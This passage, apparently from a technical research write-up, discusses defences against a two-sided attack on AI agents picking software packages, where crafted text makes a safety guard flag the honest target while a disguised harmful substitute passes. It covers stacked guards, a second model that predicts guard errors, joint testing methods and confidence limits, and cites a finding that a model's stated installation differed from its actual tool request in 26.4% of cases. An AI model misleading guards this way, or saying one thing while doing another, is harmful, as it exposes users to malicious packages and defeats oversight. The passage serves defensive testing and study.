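A second guard can review the first one's flags before a person has to. It should come from a different model family, since attack text written for one Llama Guard version often worked on another but rarely on GPT-4o. To counter both halves of the attack, the system could also block the leading option only if both guards flag it and accept a replacement only if both pass it.

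If the verdicts are independent and have the probabilities from the earlier voting example, both guards flag the target with probability 0.83 × 0.04, or about 0.033, and both pass the substitute with probability 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The attacker gets both results about 1.5% of the time, compared with 74.7% against the first guard alone.

This arrangement is untested, and an attacker could exploit it by making the substitute the leading option. The lenient rule would then apply to the substitute, which would pass 95% of the time (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) instead of 90%. More openly harmful packages would get through the same way. An operator could limit the lenient rule to packages with a long record of passing, but that would favour established publishers.

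In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) used a second model that reads the text and the guard's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. They wanted to monitor guards in services where privacy rules prevent people from reading the traffic. They used 13 public datasets of attacks and ordinary text, and always tested the second model on a dataset it hadn't been trained on.

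The best version used GPT-5.4 with ten solved examples. The third column below shows the accuracy of its predictions. The guard would reach the same accuracy if the system reversed every verdict the second model predicted to be wrong.

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Second model's accuracy | Guard's errors found | Alarms about errors that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 72% | 75% |
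| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% | 62% | 74% |

The weakest guard gained 26 points, while the others gained 11 and 14, so a guard that is already good may benefit less. The results also varied between datasets. With Qwen3Guard, the version in the table improved accuracy on only six of the 13.

Smaller models also estimated the probability that each verdict was right, but these probabilities were unreliable on new kinds of text. Even for the best combination, the stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The probabilities were more useful for ranking verdicts by trustworthiness. With the best rankings, an operator who tolerated errors in 10% of accepted verdicts could accept 24% to 36% of all verdicts without another check. At a tolerance of 15%, the range was 38% to 52%.

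At the stricter setting, that would still leave roughly two-thirds or more of the verdicts to check, far too many for a person. The second model would be more practical if it checked only flags on leading options. Flags it rated doubtful could go to a reviewer, and the rest could take effect immediately.

The second model could in principle help against both halves of the attack, because it also looks for harmful items that the guard has passed. But most errors in the study were missed harmful items. The guards missed 46% to 59% of harmful items and falsely flagged only 6% to 10% of harmless ones, so the study provides little evidence about false flags and none about deliberately induced ones. The second model also reads the same text as the guard, and nobody tried to write text that would mislead both.

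### Testing both halves together

A test that measures false flags on some packages and missed attacks on others can't show how often a two-sided attack would succeed. The two errors have to happen in the same trial. Suppose a tester runs the same attack 100 times against each of two guards:

| Result in 100 trials | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Target flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Substitute passed | 50 | 50 |
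| Both in the same trial | 5 | 45 |

Guard A's strictness might vary from run to run, so that it usually flags both packages or passes both. Guard B might be easy to mislead in some settings and hard in others. The two guards have the same separate error rates, but the attack has nine times as many chances against Guard B. If the separate rates are a and b, the joint rate can be anything from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b.

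A better test would run each task in four versions with the same agent and candidates: no attack, an attack on the target only, a disguised substitute only, and both together. In each trial, the tester would record:

- whether the guard flagged the target,
- whether the guard passed the substitute,
- whether the agent chose the substitute.

The version without an attack shows whether the guard flags the target anyway, so the tester doesn't blame the attacker for those flags. Comparing the last two versions shows what the attack on the target adds. With the preferences in the running example and an attack that always fools the guard, an agent would choose the substitute in about 30 of 200 trials when only the substitute is disguised, and in about 75 when the guard also flags the target. The tester should also count how often the agent stops, asks a person or chooses the honest third option,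 because otherwise a defence that makes every agent give up would look perfect.

The test should also have the agent request the installation through a tool. Louck and colleagues found that what gpt-oss-120b said it would install differed from what it requested through a tool in 26.4% of cases.

A test needs to record the guard's decisions and the agent's separately because either can stop a bad choice. *0%, 45%, or 99%* measured how easily a test can attribute one's refusals to the other. The researchers placed a guard, WildGuard, in front of two chat models and sent harmful requests. When the guard blocked a request, the system returned a fixed message without calling the model, so the researchers could count the guard's blocks and the model's refusals separately.

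| What the guard read | Blocks by the guard (of 100) | Refusals by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request hidden in a picture | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The third row can't occur in a real system, because the attacker sends only the disguised version, but it can occur in a test if the software gives the guard the wrong field from the test data. In another comparison, a guard that could read pictures produced 99 of the 100 refusals recorded in its test, while a guard that couldn't read them produced none of the 91 recorded in its own. Judged by total refusals, 100 and 91 out of 100, the two guards appeared almost equally safe.

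These were harmful requests to chat models, not choices among packages, but the same confusion could affect a test of a two-sided attack. If the agent doesn't choose the substitute, the guard may have blocked it or the agent may have preferred another package. An operator who wrongly credits the guard could lose that protection by switching agents. If the agent doesn't choose the target, the guard may have flagged it or the agent may have believed a false claim about it. Fixing wrongful flags requires a better guard, while countering false claims requires something like the standing check.

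A defence that has never failed in testing can still fail. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate, which is approximately 3/n. This limit is about 3% after 100 trials without a success and about 1% after 300.

The standing check changed none of 348 honest selections, so by this rule it could still change up to about 0.9% of honest selections. (Louck and colleagues use a slightly different method and give 1.1%.) The rule applies only to independent trials. Removing the false sentence stopped all 72 attacks on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which suggests that at most about 4% of such attacks would still succeed, but the 72 cases came from 24 pairs of packages. If the three versions of each pair always gave the same result,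 there would be only 24 independent trials, and the limit would be about 12%.

The calculation also covers only the attack used in the trials. A tester should therefore let attackers study the defence and revise both the text aimed at the target and the substitute's listing. The tester should then run new trials on packages that nobody used while preparing the attack.
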